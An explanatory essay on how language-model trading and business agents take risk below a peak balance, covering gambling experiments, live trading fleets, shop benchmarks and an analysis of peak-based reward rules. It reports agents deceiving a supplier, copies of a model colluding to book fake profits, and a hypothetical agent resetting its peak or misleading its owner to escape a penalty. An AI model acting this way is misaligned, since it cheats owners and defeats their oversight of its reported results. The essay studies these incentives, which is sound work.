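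None of these researchers measured how much risk a trained program takes at different distances from its peak. Duong and Huynh came closest, reporting that their program had 43% of its money in SPY on average when the VIX was high and 88% when it was low. But the VIX is often high when the account is in a drawdown, so these figures don't show whether the program was responding to its peak or to a turbulent market. Because drawdown is one of the program's inputs, they could test this by changing only that input and recording how the position changes.

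## Language models that gamble and trade: experiments and live records

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can trade even if their training included no drawdown penalty or other incentive related to trading. A user describes the account and the market in a written instruction, called a prompt, and the model outputs an order. If such a model responds to a peak, it probably does so because of the human writing in its training data or the wording of the prompt. In laboratory tests, two models bought more often below a peak, and six went bankrupt more often when they could choose their own stakes. In two live records from 2026, risk changed little after losses, possibly because people had set the level of risk in advance.

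### A direct test of the peak

Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, varied a share's peak price while keeping the investor's gain the same. In each trial, a model had 30,000 in cash and ten shares bought at 300. The prompt gave the current price, the all-time high and low, the time left and the balance of buy and sell orders. The model had to either buy or sell.

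For example, a price of 385 could come with an all-time high of 385 or 495. In the second case the share was 22% below its peak, but the gain since purchase was the same. The researchers also tested shares that had fallen below 300, which put them below both the purchase price and the peak. The table shows how often each model bought in 100 trials.

| Model | Above the purchase price, at the peak | Above the purchase price, below the peak | Below both |
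|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15 | 87 to 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fewer than 16 | 16 | 65 to 74 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 14 | 13 | 80 to 93 |

The last column gives a range because the models bought most often when the share was at its all-time low and somewhat less often when it had partly recovered.

GPT-4o bought five times as often below the peak as at it (p < 0.01). Llama also bought more often below the peak, but Qwen did not. Buying adds to a risky position, so GPT-4o and Llama took more risk below the peak, whereas many human shareholders simply keep their shares. The purchase price mattered far more than the peak. For GPT-4o, a fall below the peak added 12 purchases per 100 trials, and a fall below the purchase price as well added more than 70. Among the Barclays customers, the two prices had effects of similar size.

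Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the result to loss aversion measured from the peak. But the high and the low were almost the only information about past prices in the prompt, so a model might have judged a price at the top of its range to be expensive and one well below it to be cheap, which doesn't require a dislike of losses. The prompt also asked the model to explain its "emotion", which may have encouraged it to imitate a human investor. The instruction to keep the portfolio balanced can't explain the sales at the peak, because the shares made up at most 14% of the account and balancing it would have meant buying more.

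The researchers then put up to five Llama traders into a simulated market of about 1,000 traders, most of which followed fixed rules. In one run, the Llama traders placed about as many buy orders as sell orders overall, but at new all-time highs they placed 102 buy orders and 291 sell orders. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that such traders can reproduce the low returns that Li and Yu reported after all-time highs. That conclusion is much less certain, because they ran each version of the market only five times, and with five Llama traders the effect varied between runs by more than its average size.

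All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each of these sold its whole position after a single fake headline. They also simulated a market with 400 traders that copied a model's tendency to sell when prices fall. These traders deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Selling into a falling market reduces risk, the opposite of what GPT-4o did below the peak. But Wang and Saxena studied crashes and false news, so their results don't show how the newer models would respond to a past high in a calm market.

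### A losing game with free stakes

A single prompt can describe a fall from a peak, but when a model manages an account, its balance depends on its own earlier decisions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine for many rounds. Each game began with $100. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it cost the player an average of 10 cents per dollar staked. The model could stop after any round, and not playing at all gave the highest average result.

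The stake was always $10 in half of the games. In the other half, the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100, up to what it had left. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, with 32 different prompts.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes | Bankrupt with free stakes | Average rounds with $10 stakes | Average rounds with free stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |
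| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its stakes than when it had to bet $10 each round. This comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and on average the models stopped sooner. With free stakes, one large bet can end the game, and Gemini lost everything on its first bet in about a fifth of its 1,600 free-stake games.

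The models often went bankrupt even when told the payout and the probability of winning, which together are enough to work out that the game loses money. Among prompts of similar length, including this information lowered the bankruptcy rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

### What a 58% rise after a loss means

Lee and colleagues also measured each stake as a share of the model's remaining balance. After one loss, this share rose by an average of 58% when the model could choose its stakes and 10% when they were fixed. Part of the rise occurs because a loss shrinks the balance. A player who stakes $10 out of $100 and loses has $90 left, so another $10 stake is 11.1% of the balance instead of 10%, a rise of 11%.

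The larger the first stake, the larger this automatic rise. If a player stakes a share s of the balance, loses and stakes the same amount again, the share rises by

s / (1 − s).

If a model loses $30 from a balance of $100 and then bets $30 again, the stake's share of the balance rises by 43%. With a $37 stake, the rise is about 59%. When the models could choose their stakes, they bet roughly 30% of their balance on average, so much of the 58% could have come from repeating the same stake. Lee and colleagues recognise this problem and describe their measure as exposure to risk after a loss, not as proof that the models raised their bets.

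The averaging method also pushes the figure up, because it counts every fall in the stake's share of the balance as zero. Suppose a player with a very large balance chooses between $10 and $20 at random each round. The stake doubles a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same or falls, so the average rise on this measure is 25%, although the player is not reacting to losses. The models that were free to choose their stakes also showed an average rise of 28% after a win, even though a win makes an unchanged stake a smaller share of the balance.

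However, even keeping the same stake after a loss can mean a greater appetite for risk. A cautious player would reduce the stake, as an investor following the Grossman–Zhou rule does. The 58% figure therefore suggests that the models accepted more risk relative to what they had left, but we can't tell from it how often they deliberately tried to win back a loss.

### The freedom to revise the stake

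Lee and colleagues gave Llama four versions of the game to find out which part of the freedom to choose stakes mattered. When the stake was always $70, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose a stake of up to $70 at the start and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%. The rate was 85% when it could choose again every round, still up to $70, and 80% when it could stake everything it had.

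The large increase came when Llama could revise its stake after each result. Lee and colleagues conclude that letting players change their stakes is dangerous because it allows them to chase losses. Llama also played for longer, which explains part of the increase. It usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could revise the stake. Anyone who never stops playing a game that loses money on average will eventually go broke, even without raising the stakes.

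Llama also didn't always start playing. When the researchers repeated the comparison, it went bankrupt in 6% of games with a fixed stake and 82% with a revisable one, but it bet in only 56 of the 100 fixed-stake games. Gemma bet in only 21 of them, and its bankruptcy rate was 1% with a fixed stake and 15% with a revisable one.

The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, because in one version of the game it always placed at least one bet. With a fixed stake of $70, it played 2.9 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 20% of games. When it could choose any stake up to $70, it staked less on average ($48) but played 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games. Lee and colleagues then counted only bankruptcies that occurred before Gemini had staked $200 in total. The rates were 18% with the fixed stake and 34% when Gemini chose its stake, so longer play explains much of the gap but not all of it.

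The researchers also examined the internal states of Llama and Gemma, the long lists of numbers that represent each model's current situation. They compared these states in rounds with unusually high and unusually low stakes, after allowing for the balance and the round. Adding the difference to the models' internal states made both models bet more, and removing it made them bet less. Gemma also bet more when the researchers removed the part of its state that tracked its balance, so that part seems to have restrained its betting at least somewhat.

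### Targets that moved up

Some prompts told the model to set a target and consider it when making decisions. To test the effect, Lee and colleagues used a second game, in which the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. Each gamble lost 10% of the stake on average, but one paid 1.8 times the stake half the time and another paid nine times the stake only 10% of the time.

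Across the six models, having a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% and led the models to choose the riskiest gamble more often. Telling a model to maximise its reward had almost no effect on bankruptcy in this game. The effect of a target varied widely between models, adding 33 percentage points to GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate but less than one point to Gemma's.

The targets were poor stopping points because the models often raised them. By the researchers' main count, a model raised its target in almost half of the games with a target prompt and in 11% to 17% of the others. For that count, the researchers treated some vague remarks about the balance as targets. When they counted only targets a model had stated outright, the rate was 25% to 37% with the prompt and almost zero without it. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for at least $500.

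Such a target rises with success, like a high-water mark. Suppose a model starts with $100 and a target of $150, reaches $200 and then raises its target to $500. Its money has doubled, but its shortfall from the target has grown from $50 to $300. Its drawdown, however, is zero because $200 is a new peak.

Other models used the starting balance of $100 as a target. After a loss left GPT-4o-mini with $70, it set a target of $100, and its output cited "the need to recover from the previous loss". Claude 3.5 Haiku, with $66 left, also set a target of at least $100. In both cases, $100 could also have been the highest balance so far, and Lee and colleagues did not separate the two. They report stakes after wins and losses, but not at different distances from the game's highest balance.

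### The disposition effect in simulated markets

Bets on the slot machine lose money on average, so playing on is a mistake in itself, whereas a trader in a market can have good reasons to keep a losing asset. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated markets with 20 or 24 traders, all of them language models, and used fourteen models in all. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% a round and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout.

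The traders were more likely to sell when the last price was above their average purchase price, which is the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui had asked every trader to forecast future prices. Traders who expected higher prices were less likely to sell, but the effect of the purchase price remained after the researchers controlled for these forecasts. That makes it less likely that the traders held on to losing shares only because they expected them to recover. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues could not run this check on the Barclays customers because they did not know the customers' price expectations.

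However, the traders received their first four shares for free, and Ouyang and Sui assigned these a purchase price of 14, which was also the share's true value. A trader who never bought another share therefore had a "gain" whenever the price was above true value, when selling would be sensible. The forecasts only partly solve this problem, because a trader may sell an overpriced share without being sure when its price will fall. A better test would compare traders who had paid different prices for the same share.

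The experiment also concerns the purchase price rather than the peak. As in the Barclays sales, traders kept a risk rather than adding to it.

### The DXRG fleets

Laboratory games last a few minutes and involve no real money. DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that runs trading agents for its users, has published a much longer record. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly checks an account and can place orders without asking its user. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of these agents, called fleets.

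In the first fleet, 3,505 accounts traded twelve speculative cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second fleet began in June and traded perpetuals (futures contracts with no expiry date) on the exchange Hyperliquid. By mid-August it had included between 500 and 599 agents. Most of their accounts held $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices.

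Users of both fleets chose settings from 1 to 5 for risk, trade size, trading frequency and two other features, and could add written instructions. In the second fleet, each extra step on the risk setting raised leverage by 0.425, so an agent at level 5 used about 1.7 more leverage than one at level 1. If the user specified a leverage in the written instructions, the agent usually followed it closely. Barton and colleagues write that nothing else they measured, including market conditions and recent profit or loss, had a comparable effect on position size.

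Many of these agents lost money and could have reacted to it. The second fleet lost around $217,000 over about seven weeks in June and July, and in one week in August only 15% of active agents made money. But the researchers give no figure for the effect of recent profit or loss, so it may have had a small effect. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, and changes in each agent's behavior over time accounted for the other 40%.

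Agents' risk also varied when their leverage was stable. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile prices had been. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices swung 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Agents also tended to take larger positions in more volatile markets. The exchange forcibly closes a leveraged position when its losses become too large, which happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. An agent's risk can therefore rise if its losses come in a volatile market, even if its leverage hasn't changed.

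About 43% of the positions in the record moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, and almost half of those still ended in a loss. The agents may have been holding out for the earlier price to return, like the shareholders who won't sell below a high, or they may equally have had no rule for taking a profit. Barton and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

### Hygentra's 2,627 trades

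Hygentra, a company that sells AI trading tools to private investors, looked more directly at what agents do after a loss. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers four of the company's agents between February and August 2026. The agents made 2,627 trades, 2,144 simulated and 483 with real orders on Hyperliquid. Each agent had its own strategy, such as following trends or betting on reversals.

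For every trade, the model set a stop, the price at which software would close a losing position. Naja and colleagues call the distance to the stop the "declared risk". The table shows the median declared risk after different results.

| Agent's strategy | After a win | After one loss | After two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Trend-following | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
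| Breakout | 1.25% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reversal | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

No agent widened its typical stop after losing, and the breakout agent tightened its stop. The models had the opportunity to react because they could look up their earlier trades and were prompted to use that information.

However, the amount a trader puts at risk depends on the size of the position as well as the distance to the stop. With a 1% stop, a $1,000 position risks about $10 and a $3,000 position risks about $30. An agent could therefore triple its bet after a loss without changing its declared risk. Naja and colleagues can't rule this out because Hygentra had not recorded the position size for about 89% of the trades.

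They also report that the agents did not trade more often after losses, but their test was weak. They found almost no difference between the share of trades that followed a loss and the share of trades that lost money. If an agent holds one position at a time, these shares must be nearly equal, because exactly one trade follows each loss, no matter how quickly it comes. The test could detect something only because the agents sometimes held several positions at once. Measuring the time between a loss and the next trade would have been more informative.

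Naja and colleagues work for Hygentra, and they present the agents' discipline as a reason for private investors to consider such products. They have published the trades so that others can check their calculations, and they also report that the momentum agent, which made more than half of the trades, lost money on average. Another of their findings is that one agent held up to seven positions at once and stayed above its limit of five for 28 days. Barton and colleagues also studied their own company's systems, but there is less reason to suspect them of flattery, since they report that the second fleet lost money and did worse than ordinary traders on the same exchange.

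### How fixed settings and limits could explain the difference

The laboratory and live results may agree more than they first appear to. In Lee and colleagues' game, Llama rarely went bankrupt when every bet had to be the same size as its first. An agent whose user has chosen a level of risk in advance is in a similar position. The DXRG agents could still vary their leverage, but they mostly treated the user's choice as an instruction.

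Prompts can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), simulated traders told to be loss-averse kept a losing trading style longer than traders without that instruction. Ouyang and Sui reduced price bubbles in their markets by telling the traders to avoid particular biases. In the slot-machine study, an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the difference between free and fixed stakes. A model that gambles when a prompt describes a casino and asks for a target might therefore stay cautious when a prompt sets a normal level of risk, as Hygentra's prompt did.

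Newer models also respond to information about risk. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, had models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 trade through software that could reduce or block their orders. Reports from this software changed the positions the models proposed next. False reports also affected the models and could make them too cautious.

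Limits outside the model protect better because they work even when the model ignores its instructions. Hygentra's software closed positions at their stops, and 97.5% of all losses, measured as percentage returns, stayed within the declared risk. That figure reflects the software more than the model's self-control. For almost two weeks in August, a configuration change disabled the stops, and the models had no way to replace them.

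In DXRG's record, agents that calculated how far the price could move before the exchange would close their position did not take smaller positions, and they had more forced closures than agents that didn't make the calculation. Barton and colleagues calculated that if software had closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly because there would have been fewer forced closures. The agents overall would still have lost money.

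Wang and Saxena examined seven published designs for trading agents and found that none of the released programs enforced a stop or a position limit outside the model. In their simulated market, strict loss limits removed the extra fall that the 400 selling traders had caused. But limits can also force many traders to sell at once, as happened at multi-manager hedge funds.

Fixed settings and limits are one possible explanation, but the models and the available choices also differed. The slot-machine study used older and mostly small models, while most agents in DXRG's second fleet ran on qwen3.7-plus, a 2026 model. Traders in a real market can also choose among many assets, whereas slot-machine players can only quit or make another bet that loses money on average. To separate these explanations, researchers could run one model in a live market with free stakes and with fixed stakes.

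The live records may also hide users' reactions to losses. A DXRG user who has lost money can raise the risk setting, and the agent will then use more leverage. In the data, the agent appears to be following its settings, even if the user is gambling for resurrection. DXRG stores every settings change, so it could check whether users tend to raise the risk setting after losses.

Neither DXRG nor Hygentra measured how risk changes with an account's distance from its peak. A recent loss is a poor substitute for that distance. If an account falls from 100 to 70 and then recovers to 75, Hygentra's test would count its next trade as following a win, although the account is still 25% below its peak. Hygentra can't calculate these drawdowns without the missing position sizes. DXRG records the value of each account in its second fleet about every two and a half minutes, so it could compare the same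 agent's positions at the peak and at different distances below it.

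## An agent in charge of a budget: what three peak-based rules would reward

A language model that runs a shop has to spend money weeks before it earns any. Its owner gives it a bank account with a starting balance, and it orders stock, sets prices, buys advertisements and answers customers without asking for approval. An owner who wants to protect the money might judge the agent against the highest balance so far. Whether this makes the agent more careful depends on what the owner counts as the balance and how the peak affects the agent's reward.

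### What agents do with money

The best-known tests come from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent receives $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and pays $2 a day for the location. It is told that only its final bank balance counts, not "unrealized potential profits". According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Some of the money came from dishonest bargaining. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts.

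Agents have also improved at running real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the Claude model running a shop in the company's San Francisco office lost money at first, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. The prompt for the first version of the shop, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, set a simple limit on losses by warning the agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Unlike a drawdown limit, that floor stays at zero however much the shop earns.

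Starting a business is harder than running an established shop. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, and all fifteen lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them all. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and a little over three days. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mainly because of heavy advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, but it spent only $65 per business on advertising and took first place with an average loss of $89. Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

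Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven agents had $300 each and 72 hours. They earned nothing, and almost all chose to sleep most of the time. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100, but running the models cost around $2,800, which the agents' balances didn't include.

### Cash, stock or profit

An agent is given a budget to spend, but if the owner measures the peak in cash, every purchase counts as a loss until the agent sells the goods. The table shows five events at a small shop under three possible measures of the peak.

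| Event | Cash | Cash plus stock at cost | Profit to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner provides 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The agent buys stock for 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| It sells half the stock for 30 | 90 | 110 | 10 |
| The owner withdraws 20 | 70 | 90 | 10 |
| The remaining stock proves unsaleable | 70 | 70 | −10 |

If drawdown is measured in cash, the agent has a 40% drawdown after an ordinary purchase but no new drawdown when half of the stock turns out to be worthless. Including the stock solves both problems, but the owner's withdrawal still counts against the agent. Profit to date correctly excludes the withdrawal. However, a percentage drawdown makes no sense for a profit that starts at zero, so the owner would have to measure the fall in dollars or add the profit to the starting capital.

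*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 to run online stores for a simulated year, with five runs per model. Its "total assets" measure was close to cash, counting money in the bank and payments on the way but not stock. One typical order of 40 items cost ¥2,447 on the first day and brought in no spendable cash until day 16. Customers' payments counted as assets once the agent had shipped the goods, nine days before the cash became available, so the whole purchase looked like a loss for about a week.

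Fan and colleagues then ranked the models by their largest fall as a share of their peak. This measure was somewhat informative about safety, since each of the four models that ever went bankrupt had an average fall of more than half its peak. But it was a poor guide to profit. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most and finished with ¥1.43 million, though its falls averaged 28% of the peak. The version of GLM 5.2 with the smallest falls, 13%, finished with ¥301,000. The researchers also found that large cash reserves helped agents survive but limited their growth.

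Their ratio differs from the usual maximum drawdown because they divided the largest fall by the highest assets of the whole year, even if that high came after the fall. If a shop's assets fall from 100 to 60 in January and then climb steadily to 1,000 by December, this counts as a fall of 4% instead of 40%. An agent whose assets eventually grow can therefore take large early risks without much effect on its ranking.

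If stock counts toward the balance, someone has to decide what it is worth. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores with goods in January, never sold enough of them and went bankrupt in May. With stock valued at cost, its books could have looked healthy for much of that time. The same simulation lets agents get rid of unwanted stock for 10% of what they paid, so goods that cost 40 might be worth anything from 4 to more than 40. The value of stock also depends on where it is. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents that supply several vending machines from a shared warehouse, where goods can't earn anything until someone makes a paid visit to put them on the shelves. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple stock-control rule.

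Profit depends on the same valuations, and an agent under pressure may exploit them. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), agents ran six firms in a simulated coffee trade. Two rival roasters had to reach a net income of $8,000 in 30 days or face replacement. When copies of GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they created paper profits by trading at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000, although it had cost about $7. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000, because the kilogram it bought stayed on its books at the price it had paid. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival roaster, it refused to take part.

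To fix this, the researchers marked leftover stock down to recent market prices at the end of the period. Inflated trades then occurred in only one of the three runs with two copies of Astra. But the copies also found a loophole. They stopped selling their best coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation allowed. For a shop with a peak-based rule, such a trade would also create a false peak, and the accurate balances that followed would look like a drawdown.

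Even an accurate profit figure leaves out some of what a business owns. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) graded agents on the cash a simulated software company held after 500 days. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let the company's customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million, second only to Claude Fable 5. That result is good by this measure but worse for an owner who wanted to keep the company running.

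For a shop, the best compromise is probably cash plus stock, with the stock valued at cost or the recent market price, whichever is lower, and the total adjusted for money the owner adds or withdraws. This doesn't work for an advertising account. If an agent spends 40 on advertisements that will bring in 60 next month, all three measures fall by 40 today because the books don't record the advertisements as an asset. *DARA* (2026) describes a different approach, in which two language-model agents divide an advertising budget between time periods. The first proposes a division based on a few past examples, and the second adjusts it according to how much an extra dollar would earn in each period. This method doesn't need a peak, but it does need a good estimate of what the extra dollar would earn.

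### Three rules and two losing bets

Suppose the owner has chosen a measure, and the account stands at 90, below its peak of 100. The agent has two decisions left. At each one it can make a bet, such as ordering a large batch of a product that may not sell. The bet has a 45% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses 10. Each bet loses 1 on average, so an owner who cares about the average result would want the agent to refuse both.

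The owner could use any of three rules:

- **Bonus:** the agent's reward is the amount by which the account finishes above 100.
- **Drawdown deduction:** the reward is the final value minus the final drawdown, with both measured in points.
- **Bonus with shutdown:** the agent earns the same bonus, but the owner closes the account if it falls to 80, and the agent loses future funding worth F to it.

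The results below are predictions of what an agent that maximised its expected reward would do. No one has tested these rules on the agents described above.

| Rule | Reward for refusing both bets | Expected reward if it takes the first bet and then chooses well | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0 | 2.025 | Bets |
| Drawdown deduction | 80 | 78 | Refuses |
| Bonus with shutdown | F | 2.025 + 0.45F | Bets if F is below about 3.7 |

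Under the bonus rule, the agent earns a bonus only if it wins both bets, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.45, or 20.25%. The account then finishes at 110 and the bonus is 10, so the expected bonus is 2.025. Refusing to bet earns nothing, so the agent bets. If it loses the first bet, the second cannot earn it a bonus, because a win would only bring the account back to 90. Even if the agent stops after that loss, the account finishes at 88.55 on average, so the betting costs the owner an average of 1.45. Reducing the bonus to 20% of the gain would not change the agent's decision, because the expected bonus would still be positive, at 0.405.

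With the drawdown deduction, an agent that refuses both bets gets 90 − 10, or 80. If it bets once, it gets 100 after a win and 80 − 20, or 60, after a loss, for an average of 78. A second bet would lower its expected reward from 100 to 93.5 after a win and from 60 to 58 after a loss.

This rule works below the peak because it counts each point gained or lost twice, once in the value and once in the drawdown. At 90, the agent therefore accepts a bet of this size only if the bet makes money on average. At the peak it would be more cautious, like a trading program with the same kind of penalty, and would need a better than two-thirds chance of winning to accept the bet. Other penalty shapes would give different results.

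The shutdown changes the first decision under the bonus rule. A loss from 90 takes the account to 80 and ends the agent's funding, while a win takes it to 100, from which it can bet again without reaching 80. If the agent takes the first bet, it therefore keeps F with a probability of 45% and has an expected bonus of 2.025. It bets if

2.025 + 0.45F > F,

which means that F has to be below 2.025/0.55, or about 3.68. If the bonus were only 20% of the gain, the threshold would fall to about 0.74. A smaller bonus therefore does help when the agent also has something to lose.

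The account level that triggers the shutdown matters as much as the shutdown's severity. If the owner closed the account at 70 instead of 80, the agent would take the first bet however large F was, because after a loss it could stop at 80 and keep its funding. A good alternative after the shutdown would also weaken the threat, as a good outside payoff does for a fund manager.

Real agents might not follow these predictions. Only a language model's training or prompt can make future funding matter to it. The models in the slot-machine study often took losing bets without any bonus for beating a peak, so some agents might bet under all three rules. An agent may also misjudge how much money it has left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five agents to predict how much more of their budget they would need to finish a task, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between an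 agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget.

### Holding back near a record

Under the drawdown deduction, setting a new peak can reduce the agent's later reward. Suppose the account is at its peak of 100. A holiday promotion would lift it to 120, and refunds would then bring it down to 110. The agent's reward would be 110 − 10, or 100, because the account would be 10 below its peak. If the agent skipped the promotion and finished at 105, its reward would be 105, even though the owner would have 5 less.

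A shutdown rule can have a similar effect if the shutdown point rises with the peak. With a 20% limit, a brief high of 120 raises that point from 80 to 96, leaving the agent less room for error once the refunds arrive.

The simple bonus doesn't reward an agent for delaying a guaranteed gain, because a rise of 10 earns the same total whether it comes all at once or in two steps. A risk-averse fund manager may still prefer small steps, but a risk-neutral agent has no reason to. If the owner instead pays a fixed amount for each record, an agent can earn more by delaying. An agent that could raise its monthly profit from 100 to 130 immediately would collect three bonuses instead of one by reporting 110, 120 and 130 over three months. It could do this by delaying some sales or bringing forward some costs.

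Chen and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.8 try many strategies early on, then become more passive once it had built up a cash reserve. Its score depended only on its final cash, so it had no future target to keep low, though its passivity might look like holding back. It may just have considered the reserve safe enough.

If the owner pays in proportion to the size of a gain, the agent has no incentive to split it up. For the drawdown deduction, the owner could measure the peak from monthly averages instead of the highest daily balance, so that a short-lived high would have little effect. But this would weaken the owner's protection, because an agent that made a real gain of 20 and wasted it within a week would face almost no deduction. The owner could also fix all the targets in advance, so that doing well now wouldn't raise later targets. But then a busy season could earn the agent a bonus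 it did little to deserve, and a bad season could leave it so far behind that it could reach the target only by gambling.

### Restarting to escape the peak

An agent that has fallen far below its peak may prefer to reset the peak rather than recover slowly. Suppose the account is at 70 and its old peak is 100. Under the drawdown deduction, the agent's reward is 70 − 30, or 40. If the agent moves the money to a new account with a peak of 70, its reward rises to 70 even though it has earned nothing.

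The possibility of a restart also encourages an agent to gamble beforehand. In the two-step example, suppose an agent on the bonus rule could reset its peak to 80 after losing the first bet. The second bet would then give it a 45% chance of a bonus of 10. Its expected bonus at the start would rise from 2.025 to 4.5, because it could earn a bonus on the second bet whether it won or lost the first.

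An agent could try to restart by opening another store or advertising account, or by persuading its owner that the old business had failed. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the first version of the vending-machine test, includes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, announced that it was closing the business and then objected when the daily fees continued. The model was confused and had no old peak to escape. But a monitoring system that accepted such an announcement as the end of an account would give other agents an easy way to erase a loss.

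Restarting is less attractive if the agent has to give up something valuable. In E-Commerce Bench, opening a store costs ¥500, and a store that reopens after a closure starts with the lowest reputation. Customer demand at that level is only 15% of what it would be at the highest reputation. Fan and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of stores a model opened and its final assets.

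The most direct solution is to attach the peak to the owner's money instead of to the agent or the account. Software outside the agent's control would add up all the balances and carry the old peak over to any new account. This creates a problem when the owner replaces the agent. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it. If the café had used the bonus rule and carried over the old peak, the new agent would have had to earn back $6,000 before receiving any bonus, and a large gamble might have been its best chance of getting one.

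The owner could give a successor a new peak but not let an agent decide when it is replaced. The owner might then pay a bonus for recovering money the business had already earned once, as investors do when they leave a fund below its high-water mark and move to a new one. The old agent must also gain nothing from the replacement, which is hard to guarantee if its successor is a copy of the same model and training rewards both copies' results together.

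### Cutting useful spending

Below the peak, an agent may stop buying things the business needs. The problem is worst when the owner measures cash. Suppose an agent under the drawdown deduction has 90 in cash and could buy stock for 20 that would sell for 26 shortly after the final measurement. The purchase would reduce the final value by 20 and increase the drawdown by 20, so the agent would lose 40 points of reward for earning the owner 6. With a shutdown at 80, the purchase would close the account before any of the stock was sold.

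The bonus rule can discourage useful spending even if the owner counts stock correctly. Suppose the account is at 90 when the agent makes its last decision. The agent gains nothing from a safe purchase that would add 5, because the account would still finish below 100. A risky purchase that could raise the account to 110 would be worth more to the agent, even with poor odds.

Agents sometimes cut spending even without a peak-based rule. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Its best run began with $1 million and ended with about $71,000. Claude Fable 5 kept changing its strategy and finished its best run with $12.6 million. Chen and colleagues' simple baseline, which follows fixed rules and uses no language model, did better than both, with $15.8 million. A drawdown penalty on cash would give a cautious agent like Opus 4.7 another reason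 not to invest.

Counting stock in the balance removes part of the problem but introduces the valuation disputes and false profits seen in CoffeeBench. Sugiura and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then tried to reach their targets in legal ways that could still be harmful, such as selling below cost.

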